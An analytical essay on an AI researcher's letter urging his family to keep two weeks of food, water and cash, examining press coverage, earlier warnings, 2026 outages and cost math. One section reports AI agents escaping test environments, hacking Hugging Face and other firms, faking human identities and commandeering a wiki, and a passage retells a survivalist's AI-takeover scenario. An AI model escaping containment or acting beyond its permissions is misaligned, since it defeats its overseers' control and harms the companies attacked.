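The Red Cross' *21 Weeks to Prepare* spreads a family of four's preparations over 21 weeks. Week 3 includes a gallon of water, and week 4 includes another gallon, a jar of peanut butter and some cash in small bills. A family that size could collect two weeks of food and water on the same timetable by each week buying five tins, less than a kilogram of dry food and about three gallons of water, at a weekly cost of around $14.

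Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, argued that households that prepare leave emergency services more time for the people who need them most. But some families can't spare even $14 a week. Robin Cox, a professor at Royal Roads University in Canada, told Skinner that these families may only be able to manage an emergency plan, a contact list and copies of their bank details, but that these are still worth having.

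## How the press, commentators and readers reacted

Hardly anyone seems to have argued publicly about the supplies advice in the days after Jurkovic posted the letter. News outlets in several countries summarised it, and Breitbart, a right-wing American site, questioned METR's independence. But no emergency planner, AI researcher or survivalist writer appears to have responded specifically to the advice by early December. Readers may have done so in replies to the post on X, though people who reply to a frightening post are a poor sample of the public.

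People argued more vigorously about other warnings earlier in 2026. A columnist mocked the idea of storing food as a precaution against AI, and journalists complained that AI researchers frightened people without telling them what to do. Jurkovic's readers had probably met these objections before they read his advice.

### Which part of the letter editors put first

Breitbart opened its story with the stockpiling advice. RT en Español put it in the summary line under the headline, saying that a worried specialist recommended storing food, water and cash. Neither the headline nor the summary mentioned the coin toss or anything Jurkovic asked of governments. The body of the article covered his political requests first and mentioned the supplies only in the last paragraph.

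RT also tagged the story "end of the world", illustrated it with an AI-generated picture and linked to an article whose headline calls Anthropic a "sect". As a Russian state broadcaster, RT has reasons to welcome alarm inside the American AI industry, but its summary of the letter agrees closely with Faisal's. In Colombia, Radio Santa Fe's *Aterradora carta de especialista de IA a su familia* (2026) repeated RT's text and picture the same day, so it brought the story more readers but was not an independent account.

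ANI led its story with the risk to humanity. Deccan Chronicle ran the story on 28 November with search keywords that included superhuman AI, AI regulation and a United Nations panel, but none about food, water or cash.

Faisal also began with the coin toss, and kept Jurkovic's condition about a slowdown in the headline. Faisal mentioned the supplies near the end, after the political requests, as simpler advice for families. The article also described other warnings, including an October call by around 400 scientists for an international oversight body and a September brief on AI escaping human control from a United Nations scientific panel. This makes Jurkovic look less like a lone alarmist, although scientists who want oversight don't necessarily share his odds. Faisal's wording overlaps with Breitbart's, so the two articles are probably not independent readings of the letter.

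Faisal and RT quote only Jurkovic about the letter. Neither checked his odds with another forecaster or asked an emergency planner whether two weeks made sense. Their coverage is therefore good evidence of what he wrote, but it shows almost nothing about what anyone thought of it. A headline about the end of the world doesn't show the public mood, only what an editor expected people to click on.

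### Responses to the supplies advice

Zvi Mowshowitz didn't mention the letter in the long news summary that opened his weekly newsletter on 3 December, a week after Thanksgiving, though he might have discussed it there. The summary covered topics from cryptography to Jensen Huang's testimony before Congress. His advice to readers that week to "take sensible precautions" was about upgrading their encryption.

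The closest thing to a response in the same week was *Have you turned into an AI Prepper?* (Palfrey, 2026), written on 30 November about a different text. That text was a New York Times article by Ron Lieber on preparing for AI-related disasters and other digital failures, published five days before Jurkovic's letter. John Palfrey, who heads the MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, had received many emails from friends and family forwarding the article. He expected that makers of battery packs and road atlases had sold many of them since. The emails suggest that some people were already thinking about emergency plans for AI before Jurkovic wrote to his own family, but they don't show how many, or whether any of them later read the letter.

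Responses to the forecast are scarce too. Breitbart's question about METR is a response to the forecast, since a reader has to trust Jurkovic's judgement to accept his odds but not to store water. People who thought the odds absurd could have ignored the letter, and people who accepted them had little reason to dispute the advice about supplies. The holiday probably also reduced the number of responses.

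Preparedness writers had given much the same advice the week before, though without giving odds as Jurkovic did. On 18 November, the survivalist writer Jim Cobb told readers of *The Survival Weekly Dispatch* to be able to look after themselves for at least two weeks, and preferably a month (Cobb, 2026). He also recommended keeping emergency cash within immediate reach. He wrote that he had been saying this for years, and that he didn't think society was about to collapse despite that month's bank faults and grounded flights. Three days later, in *'Be prepared for everything'*, Santucci and Yancey-Bragg (2026) reported for USA Today that experts favoured an emergency stash of essentials and saw no particular need for bunkers or months of supplies.

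Cobb and the USA Today experts commented before the letter existed, so they were not endorsing it. Cobb's only objection to Jurkovic's list would probably have been that it was short. His own includes sanitation, hygiene and medical supplies, first aid training and somewhere to go if home becomes unsafe.

### Earlier warnings and jokes about stockpiling

People had linked AI to stockpiling tinned food at least nine months before Thanksgiving. SurvivalBlog's *A Brief But Very Serious Word of Warning on AI* must have come out before the summer of 2026, because its author, the site's founder James Wesley Rawles, calls that spring and summer perhaps the last chance to move to the countryside. Rawles writes that he tries not to be an alarmist. He describes a worst case in which an AI system escapes from its developer on day 1, robs banks and payment systems on day 7, attacks the infrastructure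 of uncooperative countries on day 9 and declares world peace on day 12. He says the timing could be wrong by a factor of ten, but also that the whole process might take minutes or years, which is a far wider range.

Rawles and Jurkovic both fear an AI takeover but recommend very different preparations. Rawles wants readers on an off-grid farm with gravity-fed spring water, long-term food stores, medical gear and radios. On his timetable, a family with Jurkovic's supplies would have two days of food left when the AI system declared victory. A farm would feed people for longer, but an ordinary family could follow Jurkovic's advice. Rawles also has something to sell, since his essay recommends his book on rural retreats and a $50 newsletter subscription.

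An undated newsletter for AI-minded preppers, The AI Prepper's *Issue 001*, traces the idea to the first week of February 2026. It describes short posts on X in which unnamed technology insiders told people to learn to forage, stock up on supplies and hug their loved ones. Because the insiders are unnamed, the posts are weak evidence that any were really preparing. The newsletter connects the posts with two verifiable events: Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic on 9 February, with a statement that the world was in peril, and Matt Shumer's essay "Something Big Is Happening" two days later. Shumer compared the state of AI to the early days of COVID, so Jurkovic's own COVID comparison may have been familiar to his readers.

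Raw Story's *'I have no idea what's coming'* (2026) reported on 28 October that Farijah "Doc" St. Clair, a former member of staff at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had told Americans to start preparing for a crisis. Observers disagreed about whether to stockpile or dismiss the warning. Their disagreement is weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because St. Clair named no particular hazard, and a reader who dismissed that warning might have taken a forecast of cyberattacks seriously.

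In a Chicago Sun-Times column headed "Dear AI" the same month, Neil Steinberg mocked storing food as a precaution against AI. The joke is fair when the fear is an AI takeover, but it applies much less to a family that keeps water in case a hacker shuts down a pumping station.

Cobb was more annoyed by influencers on his own side. On 4 November, in an earlier issue of *The Survival Weekly Dispatch* (2026), he complained that some who had read one article about prepping were setting themselves up as "instant experts". He thought their audiences were confusing two news stories, one about a plan to make several US military bases self-sufficient for at least 90 days and the other about foreign governments that recommend household supplies for 3 to 10 days. Many of those governments had done so for years.

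A rumour of a 90-day national power cut, due to begin on 17 November, also spread that month. The matching number may be a coincidence. The power cut did not happen, and Cobb advised readers to consider unfollowing anyone who had said it would. Jurkovic's advice could be garbled in a similar way. Akila News had already applied his two weeks to the cash, and someone who combined the advice with the rumour could believe that an AI laboratory had predicted a three-month blackout.

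### Coxon's resignation and the question of what to do

Jacob Coxon gave the warning that most of Jurkovic's readers probably knew best. On 8 September, he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In the post, he accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and of gambling with people's lives. Revkin (2026) reproduced the post that evening in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*.

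The next day, Revkin (2026) reported in *Are We Cooked?* that Coxon's former colleague Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising advanced AI systems, had endorsed the warning. Another former colleague, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend (alignment), reposted Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that AI researchers backed the warning but the Pentagon rejected it.

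Two days after Coxon published his post, it had more than 150 million views and the singer Sheryl Crow was telling her followers to take it seriously, according to Emily Forlini's opinion piece in Fortune, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini thought the public was more willing to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. But she was frustrated that Coxon's post, which was mainly an appeal to other AI researchers, didn't help her answer a friend who covers the arts and had asked her what to do about the coming AI apocalypse.

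Jurkovic did better on that point, because Forlini's friend could follow all of his advice to the general public, both the supplies and the political requests. Forlini noted that other people had already suggested calling legislators in response to Coxon, so the supplies were the less familiar part of Jurkovic's answer.

Forlini also asked which projects to shut down, which leaders should resign and what legislation would help, and she wanted emails or screenshots showing that executives had ignored warning signs. The letter offers hardly more detail or evidence than Coxon's post. Jurkovic called for strict international rules, but neither Faisal nor RT reports that he named a bill, a treaty text or a particular project. He did point to companies that hackers had attacked with AI during 2026, which readers can look up. Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, told readers that Coxon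 wasn't really a whistleblower because he hadn't revealed anything secret about either company. In the published accounts, Jurkovic didn't reveal any secrets either, though he never claimed to be a whistleblower.

Treating the supplies as an answer to Forlini is also somewhat misleading. She asked what people should do about AI that could kill everyone, and only Jurkovic's political requests address that. He is left with the problem of turning warnings into action. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), a Time article on Coxon's resignation, describes that struggle and the AI industry's alarm.

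### Fear, ridicule and distraction

The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", in remarks that Forlini quoted. Lorenz argued that people can't correct anything without specific instances of negligence, so a general warning only makes them anxious, and anxious people support bad policy. Someone could make the same criticism of Jurkovic's letter, in which he tells his relatives he isn't sure of reaching next Thanksgiving.

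Psychologists have studied whether frightening messages work, mostly in health campaigns. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers in 2015 and found that such messages generally changed people's intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also described an effective action people could take. On that evidence, adding the supplies advice was more sensible than giving relatives coin-toss odds and nothing to do about them. But the action has to address the fear, and a reader who fears extinction could buy everything on the list and remain just as frightened.

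Cobb recommended the same preparations in his newsletter without the fear. After advising readers to keep two weeks of supplies and some cash, he told them to take a deep breath because it was going to be okay. Jurkovic couldn't honestly have offered that reassurance, but he could have sent his relatives two letters, one about supplies and one about 2030. The first would probably have alarmed nobody. But calm advice is easy to put off. Some Dutch people with too little emergency cash hadn't got around to setting more aside, and a worrying letter from a relative might succeed where an official campaign had failed.

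Another worry is that advice about tinned food can make an extinction warning look silly, as Steinberg's mockery suggests. Jurkovic gave the supplies little space, but the risk of ridicule grows when an editor moves them to the top. Breitbart's opening and RT's summary line both mentioned groceries before the argument that explained them. Anyone who writes a similar letter is likely to get similar coverage, because "scientist tells family to hoard food" is an easier story than a conditional probability. Even so, it would be odd to withhold useful advice from people one loves in order to look serious.

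The same editing matters for politics, because a reader who buys food may feel that the problem is dealt with and never write to a representative. The psychologist Elke Weber has called this the single-action bias, in which people feel less worried after one protective step and may not take the next. In one study she worked on, Argentine farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, though doing so would have protected them further. Nobody has tested whether storing food makes people less active on AI policy. It could easily make them more active, because a family that has discussed a blackout may take more interest in what causes one.

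Jurkovic asked readers both to store supplies and to email a member of Congress. The two hardly compete for money or time, since a family can build up the supplies cheaply during its weekly shopping and the email takes perhaps ten minutes. Readers who saw only RT's summary are the most likely to do just the shopping.

### Whether METR or Jurkovic has an interest

Breitbart questioned METR's independence, which matters because money from AI companies would be a good reason to read the letter differently. METR says it runs on donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for testing their models. Its largest early grant, about $17 million, came in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a charitable funding programme run by TED. AI companies have given METR free access to models and computing credits.

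METR's reliance on access to companies' models is a stronger reason for concern. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, and early on it tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. Such work requires the companies' cooperation, which a company could withdraw if it disliked METR's findings. Staff in this small field also know one another and move between employers. A critic could reasonably suspect METR of being too gentle with Anthropic.

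METR's report of 5 November 2026 is some evidence against that suspicion, because it shows that METR will publish findings that embarrass Anthropic. The report examined how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, read it as a sign that AI able to build its own successors was much nearer than people had believed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted a doubling in the company's pace of development over the previous year with its chief executive's calls to slow down. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would have been pleased to hear that it was moving twice as fast, so the report doesn't settle whether METR is fully independent.

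The broader suspicion is that warnings about AI serve the people who make it. Palfrey asked his readers whether it wasn't "a little bit weird" that many of those urging them to worry were building the technology. The suspicion applies to Coxon, who spent years at OpenAI and Anthropic, though he reportedly gave up his Anthropic shares when he left. It fits Jurkovic much less well, since METR tests models and doesn't sell them. He still has some interest, because METR becomes more important if people take AI risk seriously.

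In September 2026, *Prazne obljube pogube*, an article in the Slovenian weekly Mladina, argued that the new warnings recycled worn-out phrases and that tech moguls' calls for a slowdown weren't altruistic. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made a similar charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that favoured it. Two months earlier, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who wanted stricter AI laws. Neither Sacks nor the fund seems to have commented on Jurkovic's letter.

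Their suspicion is somewhat reasonable when applied to his political requests, since strict rules could be so expensive to follow that only large companies could afford to comply. But Jurkovic asked for a slowdown at the frontier, where the largest companies work, and it would cost them the most. Whether his requests would help them depends on how governments wrote the rules, which he doesn't discuss in the published accounts.

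*Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) combined this suspicion with a fear that Jurkovic would recognise. Ian Duncan, a software engineer, posted it on his website in October as a reply to his father-in-law, a doctor at an American public hospital, who had texted to ask whether he had heard how scared everyone was. Duncan worries about cheap, AI-powered hacking of brittle infrastructure. He isn't worried about a rogue superintelligence, and he accuses a handful of companies of using that fear to lock everyone else out of the technology. Someone with his views could reject the 2030 estimate, distrust Anthropic and oppose the rules Jurkovic wants, and still have a good reason to store two weeks of water.

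## How long essential services could fail

The widely reported AI-related incidents of 2026 cost companies a lot of money and stranded many travellers, but none seems to have left households without power, water or food for even three days. It is therefore fair to ask why anyone would need two weeks of supplies, though supporters of the advice can answer that hackers' tools are improving so fast that 2026 is a poor guide to 2027. Older disasters help show how long services could fail, because engineers repaired some kinds of damage in hours but needed months for others.

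### Hacks and escaped AI agents

Neither Faisal nor RT names the hacked companies that Jurkovic mentioned. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026), published four days after the letter, lists recent incidents that fit his description of mostly financial damage. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost $6.34 billion in assets, and attackers breached the password manager 1Password and a US Air Force cloud service. Nanos and colleagues don't specify which attackers used AI. A theft that large badly hurts an exchange and perhaps its customers, but it doesn't interrupt the water supply.

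AI's role is much clearer in the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents carried it out. In *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had left supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. The harm was unauthorised access to the companies' systems, and the public didn't lose an essential service.

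In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) counted three major incidents of this kind by September. In one of the other two, agents created fake human identities during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the other, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person with a grudge. None of the three incidents involved a power company or a waterworks.

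The public also learned about the Hugging Face attack late. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and started hacking other companies in July. OpenAI didn't disclose this until the end of July, and the full extent emerged in August. Yudkowsky and his co-writers believe superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they have a reason to emphasize the delay, but anyone can check the dates. If a similar incident reached a power company in 2027, customers might well not hear about it until they lost power.

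### The outages of November

Failures came closer to ordinary life in mid-November, when several large American services broke within a week.

| Date and service | How long | People affected | Evidence that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 November: Microsoft email and Teams | Almost 24 hours | Users in more than 70 countries | None. Microsoft blamed a software defect and ruled out AI agents |
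| 13 November: all US flight departures | Between four and five hours | Passengers on nearly 18,000 cancelled flights, including later days | None. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) blamed its equipment |
| 16 November: Chase accounts and transfers | No published figure | About 90,000 complaints, and some customers of other banks | Weak and indirect. Chase blamed a software bug |
| 17 November: Apple Pay, iCloud and App Store | No published figure, but temporary | About 81,000 complaints | None. Apple blamed a faulty internal update |
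| 17 November: a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | No published figure | NSA staff | Indirect but fairly good. An official blamed fixes for flaws that AI had helped find |

The complaint figures come from Downdetector, a website where people report broken services, as cited in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026). They undercount the people affected, since most customers who can't log in don't report it.

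Microsoft's failure lasted longest and has the fullest explanation. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), engineers had taken some capacity offline for planned maintenance, traffic from Teams had moved onto the servers that handle email, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft could normally handle all of this at once, but a dormant defect in Windows made the busy servers stop responding, which pushed their traffic elsewhere. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, said in Walker's *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (2026) that such failures had been happening for decades and had nothing to do with AI writing code.

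The theory that AI traffic had overwhelmed old systems came from Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, who told Fox News that a technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" as the cause (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). The FAA said that heavy network traffic had destabilised its old equipment, but it didn't say that AI had produced the traffic. The agency switched off its new routers the next day and went back to 25-year-old equipment (Lichtenberg, *Mullin floated superintelligence*, 2026). Officials also denied that the FAA's new $875 million AI system was involved (ABC News, *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). The FAA had also stopped the country's flights in January 2023, without AI being involved, when a damaged database file took down the system that warns pilots of hazards. Staff restored that system by nine the next morning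 (Michigan Public, 2023).

There is better evidence that hurried security fixes caused some of the trouble. AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on the rush to fix these flaws. Some systems did not "come back up" afterwards. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relayed a newspaper report that Wall Street executives had given Congress a similar explanation for the banks' outages. That headline overstates AI's role, because on this account AI found the flaws and people broke the systems while fixing them. Hurried fixes also wouldn't explain Microsoft's outage, which came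 from a defect that had been there since the summer.

These outages could still be mostly bad luck. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, told Gioino that nothing really linked them and that large outages had become rarer since about 2022. Walker found only three major outages in the 30 days to mid-November, compared with a typical five. But Downdetector can't identify causes, so rushed fixes could be causing a growing share of outages even as the total falls.

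How long these failures last matters more to a household than who was to blame. Someone whose bank and phone payments both failed that week could have used $50 in cash, but nobody needed stored water.

### What the cryptography warnings mean for online banking

Two weeks later, the US government gave people a new reason to worry about their banks. On 2 December, the NSA published a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity agencies, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told owners of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's technical guidance told them to remove some encryption methods that websites also commonly use.

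The agencies didn't say which methods were affected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, hadn't named any algorithms either, and that the experts who knew more had apparently promised to keep quiet. Rumours spread online that banks were days or weeks from exposure. People also confused the secret discoveries with a paper Anthropic had published on 30 November about theoretical weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum methods.

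On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. They said the findings didn't affect the official post-quantum standards and weren't an immediate threat to the public. But they are moving their own systems to the new methods by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that independent experts had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

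When a customer opens a banking app, cryptography proves that the phone has reached the real bank and lets the two agree on a secret key that scrambles everything they send afterwards. Someone who broke this proof could impersonate the bank, and someone who broke the key agreement could read the messages. Either break would cause an outage only if the bank suspended the app while replacing the broken method, or made a mistake by replacing it in a hurry.

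A mistake seems more likely than a sudden collapse of encryption, though this is an inference and no agency has predicted such a mistake. Banks run old software in their cash machines, branches and links with other banks, and a faster deadline leaves less time for testing. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to online banking, many for days, and TSB didn't return to normal until December. Customers could mostly still use their cards, but having some cash at home would have spared a family some worry.

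The December statements support keeping cash more than they support keeping food and water. Paoletto pointed out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that cryptography also protects electricity grids, but the agencies haven't said that any grid is at risk. They also haven't published how long a banking or power outage could last.

### How long past failures lasted

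Past failures from any cause are a better guide to how long essential services could fail than a few weeks of AI news. In the table below, a failure outlasts a store of supplies if a substantial number of households went without the services those supplies replace (power, safe tap water or open shops) for longer than the supplies would last.

| Failure | What people lost | How long | Outlasts three days? | Outlasts two weeks? |
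|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015: cyberattack on power companies | Power for about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours | No | No |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025: voltage fault | Power for over 50 million people, plus many phones and card payments | Less than a day for nearly everyone | No | No |
| Canada, July 2022: faulty network update at Rogers | Phone and internet for over 12 million people, and debit payments nationwide | About a day | No | No |
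| Worldwide, July 2024: faulty CrowdStrike update | 8.5 million computers, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks | Hours for many, a week or more for some | No, as shops and utilities mostly kept going | No |
| North-eastern US and Ontario, August 2003: software fault and overgrown trees | Power for about 50 million people | Two days for most, four in places | Only in places | No |
| South-eastern US, May 2021: ransomware at Colonial Pipeline | Petrol at thousands of filling stations | Five days, then further shortages | Not for food or water | No |
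| Ukraine, December 2023: cyberattack on Kyivstar | Mobile service for about 24 million people | Up to eight days | Not for food or water | No |
| Berlin, January 2026: arson attack on cables | Power for about 45,000 households | About four days for the last homes | Yes | No |
| Texas, February 2021: winter storm | Power for millions, and safe tap water for over 14 million | Up to four days for power, about a week for water in some cities | Yes | Rarely |
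| United States, June 2025: cyberattack on the food distributor UNFI | Some deliveries to supermarkets | About three weeks | No, as shops stayed open with gaps | No |
| Asheville, North Carolina, September 2024: hurricane | Drinkable tap water across the city | 53 days | Yes | Yes |
| Puerto Rico, September 2017: hurricane | Power for an island of over 3 million people | Months for many, about 11 for the last homes | Yes | Yes |

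Four of the twelve failures in the table would clearly have used up three days of supplies, and two would have used up two weeks' worth. These fractions overstate how often failures last that long, because the table lists failures that people remember for being unusually bad and leaves out thousands of shorter ones.

The causes of the four failures matter more than their number because they affect how long repairs take. All four involved physical damage or extreme cold. Ice disabled power stations and burst pipes in Texas, arsonists burned cables in Berlin, and floodwater tore out Asheville's water mains. Digging up and repairing a broken pipe usually takes longer than reversing a bad software update, which a technician can do remotely.

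No cyberattack in the table would have used up even three days of food and water. The attack on Colonial Pipeline came closest to a regional emergency. Criminals got into the company's business computers, and the company itself stopped the fuel as a precaution. Drivers then made the shortage worse by filling their tanks early. Cyberattacks can last for weeks, as the one on UNFI did, but UNFI's customers could still buy other food.

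### Why an AI-assisted attack could last longer

This record is reassuring only if future attacks resemble past ones. After a hurricane, power companies borrow repair crews from states the storm missed. An attack on many states at once would leave far fewer crews to lend. The attacker could also come back, so engineers would have to make sure the intruder was gone before trusting their controls again, possibly at hundreds of sites.

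CrowdStrike's accident is the best evidence that software can break in many places at once. The company, whose security program runs on computers around the world, sent out a faulty file and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the file had disabled 8.5 million machines, and staff had to restart many of them by hand. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and published a fix the same day, but an attacker would not help with repairs.

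Ukrainian engineers ended the 2015 blackout within hours by going to substations and operating the switches by hand, which is possible only where the equipment still works and enough people know how to run it. Restoring power could take far longer if an attack damaged large transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and often take more than two years to deliver one.

Blacking out a whole country, however, would take a lot of work. The United States has about 3,000 electricity companies and 50,000 community water systems, with different equipment, suppliers and passwords. Breaking into one doesn't give attackers access to the others unless they share a vulnerable product. Teams of skilled people have needed months to prepare attacks on individual utilities. Most criminals also want a ransom, and a victim who can't operate for a month may not have the money to pay one. Governments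 with the skill to cause more damage have to consider retaliation.

Supporters' best reply is that AI agents can do skilled work cheaply and in large numbers, so the amount of work an attack requires protects a country less each year. Fear of retaliation also might not restrain an AI system that had escaped human control. But a simultaneous attack of this kind has never happened, so nobody knows how quickly a country would recover. Supporters who describe nationwide blackouts lasting weeks are reasoning from what attackers might be able to do, while sceptics rely on what has happened so far.

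### Whether defenders can keep up

AI also does skilled work for defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which Yudkowsky and colleagues describe as an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. In November, the start-up Calif used AI to help find a bug in Java, another very common programming language, and Java's owner, Oracle, released a fix. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses told the government instead of exploiting them. But Zvi Mowshowitz warned that some AI discoveries could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models, which outsiders can't download, don't have a large lead.

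A flaw still has to be fixed after it is found, and Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at repairing them. Google had also reported that hackers were using AI to study security fixes and work out which flaws they repaired. Publishing a fix therefore puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger.

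A waterworks or power company can't stop its pumps every time a supplier releases an update, and some of its equipment may be too old to receive updates. Waiting to install an update gives attackers time, but hurrying risks the kind of failure that officials blamed for the NSA's outage. David Woods, a professor emeritus of systems engineering at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations were cutting out the tests and cross-checks that catch such mistakes.

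Thompson (2026), in *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once*, blamed the month's troubles on a combination of AI attackers, neglected systems and rushed fixes. Rushed fixes seem the most likely of the three to affect an ordinary family in 2027. They are also the easiest to survive at home, because the company that made the change can usually undo it. Defenders may gain the advantage in the long run as they remove old flaws and write safer software, but 2027 is early in that process, when attackers already have capable tools and many utilities still have their old equipment.

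### Whether two weeks is the right length

Essential services are likely to fail for several days somewhere in the United States or Europe in 2027, since storms alone cause such failures in most years. No cyberattack has yet cut off power or water across a large region for more than three days, but one no longer seems far-fetched. To cause an outage of more than two weeks, a cyberattack would probably have to destroy equipment or defeat repeated attempts at repair, and there is little evidence for that.

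Three days of supplies would cover most of the failures in the table. The extra eleven days would have helped in Berlin and Texas, where some people waited longer than three days but nearly everyone had essential services back within two weeks. They would also help during longer disasters. Asheville's water failure lasted 53 days, but relief workers were handing out bottled water within days of the storm, so a family's own supply didn't need to last that long. It could have kept them out of the queue while roads were still blocked. Relief would probably take longer to arrive in a nationwide failure, which is the main reason to prefer two weeks of supplies to one.

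Storing more than two weeks of supplies helps less. A month of water for four people at the American rate is about 450 litres, and the second half would matter only if services and outside help both failed for more than two weeks. That has happened in remote parts of Puerto Rico, but it would be strange for most households to plan for it.

Cash needs to cover a shorter period than food and water. Canada's debit payments failed for about a day in 2022, and Spain and Portugal had power again by the morning after their blackout. The Dutch advice to keep enough cash for three days would have covered either outage.

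Where a family lives affects its need for supplies as much as anything AI might do. On the Gulf Coast, where hurricanes can cut off power for a week or more, storing two weeks of supplies made sense long before Jurkovic wrote his letter. A family in a city with buried cables and mild weather has much less reason to store a second week of supplies, so its decision to do so would depend more on his forecast.

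## How much the advice depends on Jurkovic's odds

Someone who thinks Jurkovic's odds are absurd can still have good reason to keep two weeks of food and water. Whether they do depends mostly on how often long outages happen where they live, what the supplies cost and how bad it would be to run out.

### Why the 2027 estimate is not the chance of needing supplies

The 2027 estimate includes a takeover, in which supplies would be useless. The supplies are better suited to a disaster like an attack that cuts off a region's power for two weeks. But if that happened in March 2027, the estimate wouldn't count it, because everyone there could celebrate as usual in December.

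The estimate is also about people in general, but a family needs to know the odds for its own home. For example, when arsonists blacked out part of Berlin, families in Munich didn't need stored water any more than usual.

Suppose someone accepts a 10% estimate and divides it into 7 points of takeover and 3 of severe disruption. (All figures here are invented.) If severe disruption had an even chance of leaving their home short of food or water, it would add 1.5 points to their chance of needing supplies. A 2% chance of a shorter AI-related outage at their home, ending before the holidays, would bring the total to about 3.5%. Someone else could accept the same 10%, think all of it was takeover, and have no AI-related reason to store anything. A third person might put the 2027 estimate at only 1% but expect so many short attacks on utilities that their chance of needing supplies was 5%.

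The 2030 estimate has even less bearing on the advice, because it covers only destruction and disempowerment, which stored supplies can't prevent. It could still matter indirectly. Before AI systems could overpower humanity, they, or criminals using them, would probably be able to black out a city. Someone who accepts the estimate should therefore expect more blackouts too, but rejecting it is a poor reason to expect fewer, because hacking a power company takes much less capable AI than defeating every government.

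### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the chance of needing supplies above which keeping them is worth the cost. If *p* is the chance of needing them, *L* the loss they would prevent and *C* their net cost, a family should keep them when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*

The net cost is what the family spends minus the value of whatever it later eats or reuses. Two weeks of supplies for four people cost very roughly $300, so the net cost is $150 if the family gets half of that back. If the supplies would prevent a loss of $5,000, the break-even probability is 150 / 5,000, or 3%. The table varies these illustrative figures.

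| Net cost | Loss prevented | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $20,000 | 0.75% |
| $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| $150 | $5,000 | 3% |
| $300 | $5,000 | 6% |
| $150 | $1,000 | 15% |
| $150 | $500 | 30% |

The prevented loss is the hardest figure to judge. A family that ran out of water might have to spend two weeks in a hotel in another state and lose wages, which could easily come to $5,000. The risk of death could justify a higher figure. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so supplies that cut the chance of a death in the family by one in 1,000 would be worth over $13,000.

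Food and water probably wouldn't reduce the risk that much in an ordinary outage. Texas officials attributed 246 deaths to the February 2021 winter storm, about two-thirds of them to cold. Tinned food does little to prevent deaths from cold. If relief arrives on the third day, or the family can drive to relatives, the supplies may save only a few hundred dollars' worth of trouble. The $5,000 figure is therefore generous for most outages, though perhaps not for a nationwide one.

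The family largely controls the net cost, unlike the chance of a blackout. If it stores tap water and food it would have eaten anyway, the net cost might fall to $20. Supplies that prevented a $500 loss would then be worth keeping if the chance of needing them were 4%.

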